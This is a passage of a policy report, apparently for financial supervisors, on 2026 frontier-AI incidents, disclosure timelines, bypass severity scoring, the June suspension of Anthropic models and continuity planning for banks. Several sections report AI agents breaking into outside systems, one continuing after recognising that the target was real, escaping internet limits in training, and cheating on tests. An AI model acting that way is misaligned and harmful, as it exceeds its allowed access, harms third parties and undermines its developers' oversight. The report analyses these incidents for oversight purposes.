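Some changes surprise the developer too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

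A model can also act outside its task, for example by entering a computer its user never asked it to access. The developer can find this in its logs, while the computer's owner may never notice. A bank that heard about such an intrusion would change its passwords, look for altered files and, if necessary, rebuild the affected systems. A grid operator would compare its controllers' settings with a clean copy before using them again.

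Both should also keep their own records of what a model does on their systems. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data when it released Fable 5, partly to investigate bypasses. If it deletes the data after that, an inquiry that starts two months after an incident will have to rely on the customer's logs.

### How long disclosure took

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into three organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that the targets were invented and that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test environment online. The restricted model Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company, whose login details the software took.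 In another incident, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the target was real.

Anthropic began searching its test runs for break-ins on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six break-ins, about 1 in 23,500. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July, although the earliest dated from April, so most of the delay came from nobody having looked sooner. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

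OpenAI was much slower to notify the Australian government. In June, one of its agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government later gave to parliament, OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September.

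The email went to an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the flaw on 19 September.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected organisation heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | From 7 April | Unclear | Anthropic was itself affected | By 23 April, through the press |
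| Break-ins by Anthropic's models | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, for two of the three | 30 July |
| Break-in at the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI model uploads a file to cheat in a test | October 2025 | Unclear | No known victim | 16 September 2026 |

In the Medicare case, 88 days passed between the break-in and the portal's closure, counted in Australian time. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it, and Services Australia then took 5 to act. Better handling of Services Australia's inbox would have saved a few days at most, while a prompt email from OpenAI could have saved about four weeks.

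According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that he said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted the company's procedures "were not up to scratch". In OpenAI's defence, it had searched billions of test and training runs and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Services Australia had at first rated the impact as low.

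The four cases probably make disclosure look faster than it is, because they leave out everything developers have found but not yet published. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. In another case, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on an abandoned German wiki. The company treated this as misalignment (behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits) and did not consider it a reportable security incident.

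OpenAI responded to the criticism on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which lets any employee flag a case for the safety teams to investigate. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally include those involving third parties, have no fixed deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have classified the Hugging Face break-in as complex.

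The framework is therefore weakest on the failures that matter most to a bank. An incident in which a model hides a mistake in a test may appear in a public report within two weeks, but one in which it breaks into a payment company may not. There is good reason to delay publishing a break-in, since the victim may need time to fix the flaw. That doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim, who can't start repairs without the information.

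### The Amazon report

A fast report can also go wrong if its recipients disagree about what it means. On the evening of 11 June, two days after the release of Fable 5, Amazon called US officials about a way around the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration that night or the next morning. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had commercial reasons to keep them available. Officials saw a national security threat, and the suspension order followed on 12 June.

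Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the order gave no details of the threat and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, already known flaws. By 30 June, after reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic described a somewhat more serious finding, that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

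Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked ordinary defensive questions. She thought the government's reaction was "way out of line" with the findings.

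The government's supporters were worried about more than those few flaws. A person familiar with its thinking said Anthropic was overconfident, had dismissed the bypass as an isolated case, and should have fixed the problem or paused access. If one method gets past the safeguards of a model as capable as Mythos, another may get it to produce something that weaker models can't.

Anthropic responds that the bypass unlocked only probably harmless work that Fable 5 blocks as a precaution. The comparison with other models is good evidence for this, although Anthropic ran it on its own product. It is much weaker evidence about bypasses that nobody has found yet. Anthropic itself says that someone will probably one day find a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

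A bank's best response depended on which reading was correct. If officials were right, attackers might soon have had a much better tool, and the bank should have patched faster. If Anthropic was right, attackers had gained nothing, and the bank's only new problem was losing the model. A short message with an agreed measure of severity would have helped the bank decide how to respond.

### Four criteria for severity

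Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of a bypass after Fable 5 returned in July. It scores a bypass on four criteria, and the total determines a provisional level from 0 (none) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

Suppose a tester at a bank finds a way to make a public model write working exploits for payment software. No other available tool can do this. The method works on eight of the ten programs the tester tries, but each takes about 30 attempts and a lot of experience with AI models. The tester tells only the developer.

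| Criterion | What it measures | The tester's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | High, since nothing else can do this |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Fairly high, but only for payment software |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known method into an attack | Low, because of the 30 attempts |
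| Discoverability | How easily attackers can learn the method | Very low, while the tester keeps it secret |

The bypass would probably score in the middle of the scale. If someone then posted the method online, discoverability would rise to its maximum, which could raise the level even though the model had not changed. If a free model could later write the same exploits, capability gain would fall to zero. Scoring stops when capability gain is zero, so a new assessment would give level 0 however widely known the method was.

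This rule would help in a dispute like the one over Amazon's report because it provides a test that others can repeat. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score at or near zero for capability gain. An official who disagreed would have to name something the bypass made possible that other models could not do.

The scale measures harm to a whole system less well. A bypass that works on a single flaw scores zero for breadth, even if the flaw is in the software of a clearing house that every bank needs. The developer may raise the provisional level, for instance when the model reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. But a clearing house may run software that nobody else uses, and the developer may not know how important that software is. A financial supervisor knows, so it should have a say in the final level.

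Anthropic has promised to tell the appropriate government officials about significant bypasses and to start countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases. It has not promised to tell banks or power companies.

### Legal duties to report

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines that start when the developer learns of an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists deadlines of 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not the public. The Act's separate reporting duty for makers of high-risk systems,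 such as AI that performs a safety function in a power grid, does not apply until December 2027.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation. The law covers only theft of a model or loss of control over it when someone dies or is injured, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

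According to the state, the Hugging Face break-in did not meet this threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI now wants the state to amend the law to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such monitoring might have revealed the Medicare break-in sooner, but it would not have ensured that Services Australia was told.

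New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The state has put its new AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, so a financial regulator should hear about incidents directly. But the act's definition of a reportable incident largely follows California's, and most of the 2026 cases would probably not meet it.

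DORA requires the affected financial firm, rather than the developer, to report incidents. The firm must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after learning of it. To compare the four laws, suppose OpenAI's agent had broken into a European bank on the dates of the Medicare case.

| Rule | Who tells whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
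| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer tells the AI Office and national authorities | Report due by 17 August, if this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| SB 53 | Developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably no report, because nobody was hurt |
| RAISE Act | Developer tells New York State | No report, because the law was not yet in force |
| DORA | Bank tells its financial supervisor | Report by 11 September, if the incident is major |

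The AI Office could have known about the break-in 24 days before the bank did. The bank's supervisor would not have heard until 84 days after it happened, even if the bank had reported on time. A power company in the same position would also have depended on OpenAI's email to learn of a break-in, because the code sets deadlines for reporting to authorities but not for warning victims.

None of the four laws appears to cover a bypass that nobody has yet used to cause harm, or a change that makes a code scanner miss more flaws. Theft of a model could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, but it is less clear that the code would cover the group that used Mythos Preview without taking a copy.

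European banks can fill part of this gap through their contracts. Under DORA, contracts for services that support critical or important functions must require the supplier to report any development that could seriously affect its ability to deliver. If a bank classifies its code scanner as such a service, it can ask the developer to report bypasses, unauthorised use and changes in performance under the same clause.

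### Warnings that arrive in time

A simple rule would require developers to tell an organisation within 72 hours of finding good evidence that a model has entered its systems. Anthropic nearly met this deadline in July, when it found the break-ins on a Friday and contacted the victims on Monday. Under this rule, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. OpenAI had far more test runs to examine, but the 72 hours would start only once it had identified the incident.

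Bypasses and stolen access need a different kind of warning because they can affect every bank, not just one victim. A public announcement might prompt attackers to look for the method. The developer could instead confidentially tell financial and infrastructure supervisors what attackers may now be able to do, since when, and with which model, but not how. The supervisors would then decide which firms need to act.

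Early warnings will sometimes be wrong. Amazon's report is a reason to mark the first severity score as provisional and include the evidence behind it. A supervisor who asks banks to watch their networks more closely for a week can withdraw the request with little disruption if other models turn out to do the same.

Banks and utilities must also be able to receive warnings. Each should give the developer a contact who is available at any hour and has the authority to disconnect a system. A test message at three in the morning would show how long it takes to reach that person.

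## Preparing for the loss of access

Even if a well-prepared bank learns within minutes that a model is unavailable, it still has to operate without it. Anthropic's customers had almost no time to prepare on 12 June 2026. At 5:21pm Eastern time, the company received a US government order covering its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. By the end of the night, no customer anywhere could use either model.

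### The suspension of June 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It put Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export controls, which restrict what a company may supply to foreigners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence to supply the models to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, and faced penalties for doing so without one. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

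The order let American users continue, but Anthropic cut them off as well because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official also said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

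Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a new letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts their number at more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. The permission also covered their foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, though customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

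| Users | What they lost | When it came back |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 approved US institutions | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Fable 5 customers worldwide | Fable 5 | From 1 July |
| Foreign Glasswing partners | Mythos 5 | No public date, and some were still waiting on 30 June |
| ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency | Its invitation to join Glasswing | By 10 September |

It is unclear when foreign partners regained access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners. On 1 July it announced the return of both models without mentioning those partners separately. The earliest dated confirmation for a foreign organisation seems to be from 10 September, when a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had Mythos 5, as Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity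 agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

That was 90 days after the order, but the controls were in force for only 18 of them. ENISA and Anthropic had also been negotiating the terms of access. The model was already out of date when ENISA got it, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI, by contrast, gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

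### What Glasswing members kept and lost

The ESRB wrote in July that the order had "effectively halted" Project Glasswing. Anthropic had said on the day of the order that all its other models were unaffected. These included Mythos Preview, the model Glasswing began with.

Reports from the following week mostly support Anthropic's account. The order did not mention Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed they could still use Mythos Preview. So Glasswing continued with an older model for at least some early members, but members lost the newest one and ENISA could not join. Elsewhere in its note, the ESRB more accurately describes the loss as a withdrawal of Anthropic's "latest models".

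Some members may have lost more than that. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports an official's claim that the teams who test the NSA's own networks could no longer use Mythos because their permission came through Glasswing. Another source told Defense One that the agency might still have earlier versions under older agreements. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept what access.

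There is little evidence of what infrastructure firms lost in practice. In South Korea, the new Glasswing members included Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK hynix, the phone company SK Telecom and the government's internet security agency. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum* reports that the controls disrupted the country's AI-based response to cyber threats. The State of AI writes that the models disappeared overnight from corporate systems in finance, health care and infrastructure. No operator appears to have publicly blamed the suspension for a service failure or a break-in.

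This is probably because Anthropic had released the two models only three days before the order, so a bank that switched to Fable 5 on Tuesday could return on Friday to the model it had used on Monday. The suspension is therefore good evidence of how suddenly access can end, but not of how much damage that can do. The same order in December would affect firms that have had months to build a restricted model into their work and cut their security staff.

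### Sovereign access risk

The suspension is the clearest case so far of sovereign access risk, in which a government cuts off a model's users. American users lost access too, but the government cleared more than 100 US institutions while foreign users still had no date for regaining access. Ko (2026) wrote in *US tightens AI export controls, extending restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6* on 29 June that South Korea's government was racing to secure access to the latest models, without clear results.

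A firm can also lose access because of another customer. Semafor reports that US officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean phone company. Tom's Hardware identifies the company as SK Telecom, which denied the allegations and said they "lack verified facts". Even if a bank in Seoul complies with the terms of access, it can't check that every other customer does.

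Buying from a second American developer does little to reduce this risk. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners on 26 June, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for selected users. A Korean bank therefore couldn't use either company's newest model that weekend.

The ESRB concludes that EU institutions cannot assume they will have early access to future models, and that the countries where developers are based could use access as leverage. BNP Paribas and the French developer Mistral have begun work on a European alternative to Mythos, according to The Next Web. A French model would protect a French bank from a US government decision to restrict access, but a Korean bank that bought it would still depend on a foreign government, in this case France's.

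In an open letter calling for an end to the controls, about 100 security professionals wrote that models like Mythos are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good". If they are right, the controls did little to stop attackers, who could use other models. Defenders could use those models too, so losing Mythos would matter less than many banks feared. Anthropic, however, considered Mythos 5 more effective at this work than any other model.

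The courts offer little protection against a sudden order, because even a fast case would usually take longer than a bank can go without an important service. Hale (2026), in *'Way out of line'*, reported on 24 June that the US government was facing a lawsuit over the restrictions. The government lifted them six days later.

### Other ways to lose a model

| Cause | Notice | Case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
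| Government order | About 90 minutes | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June |
| Developer's safety pause | Possibly none | OpenAI's pause in September |
| Retirement of a model | Usually weeks or months | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, 15 days after announcing it |
| Dispute | Depends on the contract, unless a government intervenes | The Pentagon and Anthropic |
| Outage | None | Claude stopped working for thousands of users on 2 March |
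| Price rise | One week | Fable 5 in July |
| Tighter safeguards | Little or none | Fable 5 after its return |

In September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as inference with tools, which means running a finished model that can operate other programs. A code scanner needs tools to run the software it checks, so a pause worded this broadly could stop a scanner but leave a simple chatbot working. It isn't clear that any OpenAI customers lost a service, and most press coverage described a pause in training.

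Model retirements are easier to plan for than a sudden loss of access. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That promise doesn't cover a restricted model, so a bank that relies on one should ask for the same notice in its contract.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic affected companies that had no part in it. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that once the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, neither the department nor its partners could use Anthropic's products. A phone company with a military contract could lose its code scanner this way, even if it had not broken any of Anthropic's terms.

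Fable 5 also returned in a changed form. Anthropic announced on 30 June that subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, and would then have to buy credits. It later moved the date to 12 July. Some users complained that the model had become worse at ordinary work, and Anthropic confirmed that some routine coding tasks would go to the older Opus 4.8. A bank that marked its model as "restored" on 1 July might have missed these changes.

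The length of an interruption matters as much as the amount of notice. A firm can often wait out an outage of a few hours. It needs a temporary substitute if the interruption lasts two or three weeks, like the one in June, and a permanent replacement if the developer retires the model.

### How to write and test a plan

A company should first list every use of the model, including those it did not choose. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and automated workflows that send requests to the model, and to check the settings that decide which model answers them. A tool that always uses the latest model could have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June and stopped working on 12 June before anyone at the company noticed either change. Companies should also check whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a model after the government has restricted it.

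Next, the firm decides how long it can go without each use of the model before customers or security suffer. It should set this limit according to the service, because the same model may check payments, which can wait a day, and summarise meetings, which can wait a month.

The firm then names a fallback for each use and asks who could withdraw both the original model and the fallback at the same time. A second model from the same developer would have been enough in June, when Opus 4.8 remained available, but it would not help if the developer closed the firm's account. Greenberg Traurig warns that moving work to another model may also require a new review of data handling, promises to customers and sector rules. The firm can do this review in advance instead of during an emergency.

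Published benchmarks can help narrow the choice of fallbacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, on a test of rediscovering known flaws, Mythos 5.2 scores 89.6% and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scores 81.3% without safeguards. The fallback would therefore keep about 91% of the performance but miss about 80% more flaws (18.7% instead of 10.4%). Anthropic also lists scores on a simulated hacking test of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two companies used different tasks, so the scores aren't comparable. To compare the models, a bank has to run its own test with flaws from its own software.

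A rehearsal shows whether the plan works with the people who would have to carry it out. The firm switches off the main model on an ordinary working day and measures how long the fallback takes to give acceptable results. The firm should also rehearse the return to the main model, since that model may behave differently when it comes back, as Fable 5 did.

The firm should keep its own copies of everything it needs to continue, including flaw reports, the programs that reproduce the flaws, its instructions to the model, and a record of which model version checked which code. Anthropic's default 30-day retention is too short for a bank to rely on the developer as an archive. After a real withdrawal, the firm should also record when it lost access and which substitute it used.

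### Exit plans in the EU, Britain and the United States

An exit plan describes how a firm would leave a supplier without interrupting its own services. DORA requires EU financial firms to have one for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm has to write the plan down, test it sufficiently and review it regularly. It also has to identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house.

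Under DORA, the contract for such a service must also include a transition period in which the supplier keeps serving a departing customer. This protects a bank in a commercial dispute, but it would not have helped in June, because no contract could have allowed Anthropic to ignore the order. A bank that counts on six months of continued service needs another plan for an interruption that starts the same day.

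In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, asks firms to plan for two types of exit from important suppliers. An orderly exit might be a move to a cheaper supplier, while a stressed exit might follow a supplier's collapse. The June suspension was closer to a stressed exit, even though Anthropic was in good financial health. British firms must also be able to keep their important services within the impact tolerances they have set, whichever supplier fails.

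The main American text is nonbinding guidance on suppliers that the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued in 2023. The agencies advise banks to plan how they would end a relationship, whether by moving the work to another supplier, doing it themselves or stopping it, and to consider the cost, the time and the handling of data. Outside finance, one of NERC's security standards requires power companies to assess the risks of moving from one vendor to another.

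None of these texts sets a maximum number of days for replacing an AI model. They also apply more clearly to a payments check than to a code scanner. A European bank may decide that its scanner doesn't support a critical function, since payments continue without it, and DORA then doesn't require an exit plan for the scanner. A supervisor could prevent this by asking every bank to explain how it classified the AI models it uses for security.

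### A payments check that can stop for 24 hours

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to examine 8,000 suspicious payments a day. The model clears 6,000 and passes 2,000 to staff. The bank has decided that it can manage without the model for 24 hours, but in a rehearsal, switching to another supplier takes ten days, nine days over the limit. Managers need one day to decide, the contract and the supplier's checks take three, connecting the systems takes two, and testing takes four.

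The table compares several ways of closing the gap. All the costs are illustrative.

| Remedy | Time until the check works again | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | Nothing in advance | Nine days over the limit |
| Sign the contract and connect the systems now | 5 days | €40,000 a year | Four days over the limit |
| Also test the fallback every month and let the duty manager decide | 2 hours | €155,000 a year | The last test may be a month old |
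| Also send 5% of payments to the fallback every day | 2 hours | €190,000 a year | The supplier may not have capacity for the other 95% |
| Train 60 more people to check payments | Less than 24 hours | €36,000 a year, plus €18,000 for each day of use | Hard to keep up for months |

If one person can examine 100 payments a day, the bank normally needs 20 people but would need 80 without the model. Employing the other 60 for nine days while engineers complete the ten-day switch would cost €162,000.

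If the bank expects such a loss once in ten years, the average cost of relying on staff is

€36,000 + €162,000 / 10 = €52,200 a year

This is about a third of the cost of the tested fallback. A bank with ten times as many payments would spend €522,000 a year on the staff, but its cost of testing and connecting a fallback would rise much less. A small bank may therefore do better to train people, while a large one probably needs a second model ready to take over. The large bank should still train some staff in case both models are unavailable.

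During the interruption, the bank could also reduce the work by checking only payments above a certain amount and delaying the others, or by refusing the riskiest types. This requires little preparation but makes fraud or delays more likely, so managers should choose the thresholds in advance, while they have time to compare the risks.

### Why code scanners are harder to replace

An older model can usually take over checking a bank's payments for fraud. If it caught enough fraud last spring, it will probably catch nearly as much this winter, although fraudsters change their methods. The bank will also soon learn about mistakes, because customers complain when the model wrongly stops or allows a payment.

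The standard that a fallback code scanner must meet rises whenever attackers get a better model. A fallback that finds three-quarters of the flaws may have been excellent a year ago, but attackers with a newer model can now find the remaining quarter, which the bank can't. The bank won't learn from complaints that its scanner has missed a flaw, and extra staff can't read code fast enough to fill the gap.

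Another restricted model would be a better substitute, but vetting for the most permissive work can take two weeks or more, about as long as the June suspension lasted. A bank that applies early gets a second approved supplier, but the same government decision could cut off both.

A bank can, however, often wait longer for its scanner than for its payments check. The longest interruption it can tolerate is roughly the time attackers need to catch up with a new restricted model, minus the time the bank needs to fix a flaw. In the earlier example, attackers were five months behind and a fix took two months, so a bank that lost the model on its release day and regained it within three months could still fix the flaws before attackers found them. If attackers were only two and a half months behind, the limit would be about two weeks, and the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 would have exceeded it.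 The bank can measure its own repair time but has to guess how far behind attackers are, so it should set its limit well below the formula's result.

While the restricted model is unavailable, the bank can keep fixing the flaws it already knows about. If it has 60 and fixes 10 a week, this will occupy its repair team for six weeks. It can use the fallback mainly on new code and on systems that anyone can reach from the internet. When access returns, the bank should use the restricted model to scan everything that changed in the meantime.

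### When every firm chooses the same fallback

A fallback that works in one bank's rehearsal can fail when every bank needs it at once. Suppose 300 banks name the same second supplier, which has spare capacity for 100 of them. If they all lose their main model on the same day, the supplier can either give each bank a third of what it needs or serve 100 banks and leave 200 with nothing. The banks would also compete with customers outside banking. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, many of whom would have been looking for a replacement too.

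The two suppliers may also fail for the same reason. The earlier figure of 1 in 10,000 for losing both in the same year applies only if each has a 1% risk of failing and the failures are independent. If half of the main supplier's failures come from government decisions that also stop the fallback, the chance of losing both is at least 0.5%, or 50 times as high.

A supervisor can ask each bank to name its fallback and count how many rely on the same one. It can also run a rehearsal in which all the banks switch at once. Suppliers could sell reserved capacity, but the banks would pay for computers that sit idle most of the time. If capacity is still short, a shared payments processor should have priority over a bank that can check payments by hand.

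An open model is a useful last resort because no developer can switch off a bank's own copy. The bank needs the hardware and staff to run it, and the model will probably be several months behind the best restricted ones. This lag hardly matters for payments checks, so many banks could use the same open model for them without much harm, provided each runs its own copy. If they also used the same model to scan code, they would all miss the same flaws, and attackers could study that model too. Large banks should therefore choose different fallbacks for their scanners and share what they find.

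## Supervising the developer

A bank can train staff and test a second model, but it cannot stop a developer from closing its account. That would take an authority with power over the developer, which might require it to keep supplying its customers, admit new ones, or explain its decisions. As of December 2026, authorities in Britain, the EU and the United States have considerable power to demand explanations, much less to preserve existing customers' access, and almost none to extend access to new ones.

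### Britain's critical third parties regime

Britain has the broadest powers on paper. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if it believes that a failure or disruption of the company's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on the services and the number and type of financial firms that use them, though a company that serves only one regulated firm can qualify.

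The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then write rules for the company, demand information, commission expert reports on it and, with a warrant, search its premises. They can also direct it to "do anything specified in the direction". On a plain reading, they could order the company to keep supplying British banks with a model for another 60 days. The first designations took effect only in July 2026, so it is unclear whether a tribunal would accept such an order.

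The sanctions are weaker than the powers. A regulator can criticise the company publicly, attach conditions to its services, or ban it from serving financial firms, but this part of the Act does not provide for fines. A ban would be useless against a developer that refuses to supply its model, because the regulator wants banks to keep using it. The Act also rules out a ban that would threaten financial stability, so regulators could not impose one where banks depend on the model most. A court injunction might work better, though enforcing it against a company in California would take time.

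Designation is also slow. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) allows about six months from the regulators' recommendation to a decision, usually including three months for the company to respond. If regulators had recommended Anthropic on the day it announced Mythos Preview, the decision would have come in early October, when the company was already selling later models. The designation would still have had value, because the Treasury designates a whole company and the regulators can update the list of services they oversee. The Treasury can also designate a company without a recommendation, and Parliament does not have to approve its decision.

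### The EU's oversight of technology suppliers

Articles 31 to 44 of DORA set out the rules on critical suppliers (DLA Piper, *Designation of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, 2025). The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities use four criteria to decide whether a supplier is critical: how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

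One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and make recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow them or to explain why it will not. If it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a developer with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, the maximum is

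€36.5 billion / 365 × 1% = €1 million a day

Over six months this comes to about €180 million, or 0.5% of a year's turnover. A supplier that openly rejects a recommendation does not face the penalty, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. As in Britain, the final sanction would deprive the firms it is meant to protect of the service.

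DORA affects other suppliers through their customers' contracts. On 31 July the three authorities published a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks of frontier AI. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) explains that the statement creates no new legal duties for developers. But financial firms must obtain contract terms on matters such as incident notice, audits, termination and cooperation with regulators, with stricter terms for critical or important functions.

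This method works when suppliers compete for customers, because a supplier that rejects the terms loses the sale. The developer of a restricted model can reject them and give the place to another applicant. A large bank may still get the terms it needs, but a small one may have to choose between an inadequate contract and no access.

### American bank examiners

American law does not require a formal designation before regulators can examine a bank's supplier. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, if a bank hires another company for bookkeeping, accounting, statistical or similar work, the bank's federal regulator can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Agencies can issue orders to enforce the Act, and they have long used it to examine the technology companies that process banks' transactions.

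A model that screens payments probably falls under the Act. A code scanner is less clearly covered, since it checks the bank's software and handles no transactions. Examiners could ask how Anthropic protects the code a bank sends or how it prepares for outages. But the Act does not give a bank the right to become or remain a customer.

The United States has one broader power to compel supply, the Defense Production Act of 1950. It has let presidents require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. In principle, a president could use it to make a developer serve a power company. However, Congress has to renew the Act periodically, and it is unlikely to help a foreign bank.

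### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The EU AI Act covers the model itself, whichever sector uses it. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as the risk of large-scale harm from a model's abilities. A model is presumed to pose this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including how many businesses use it.

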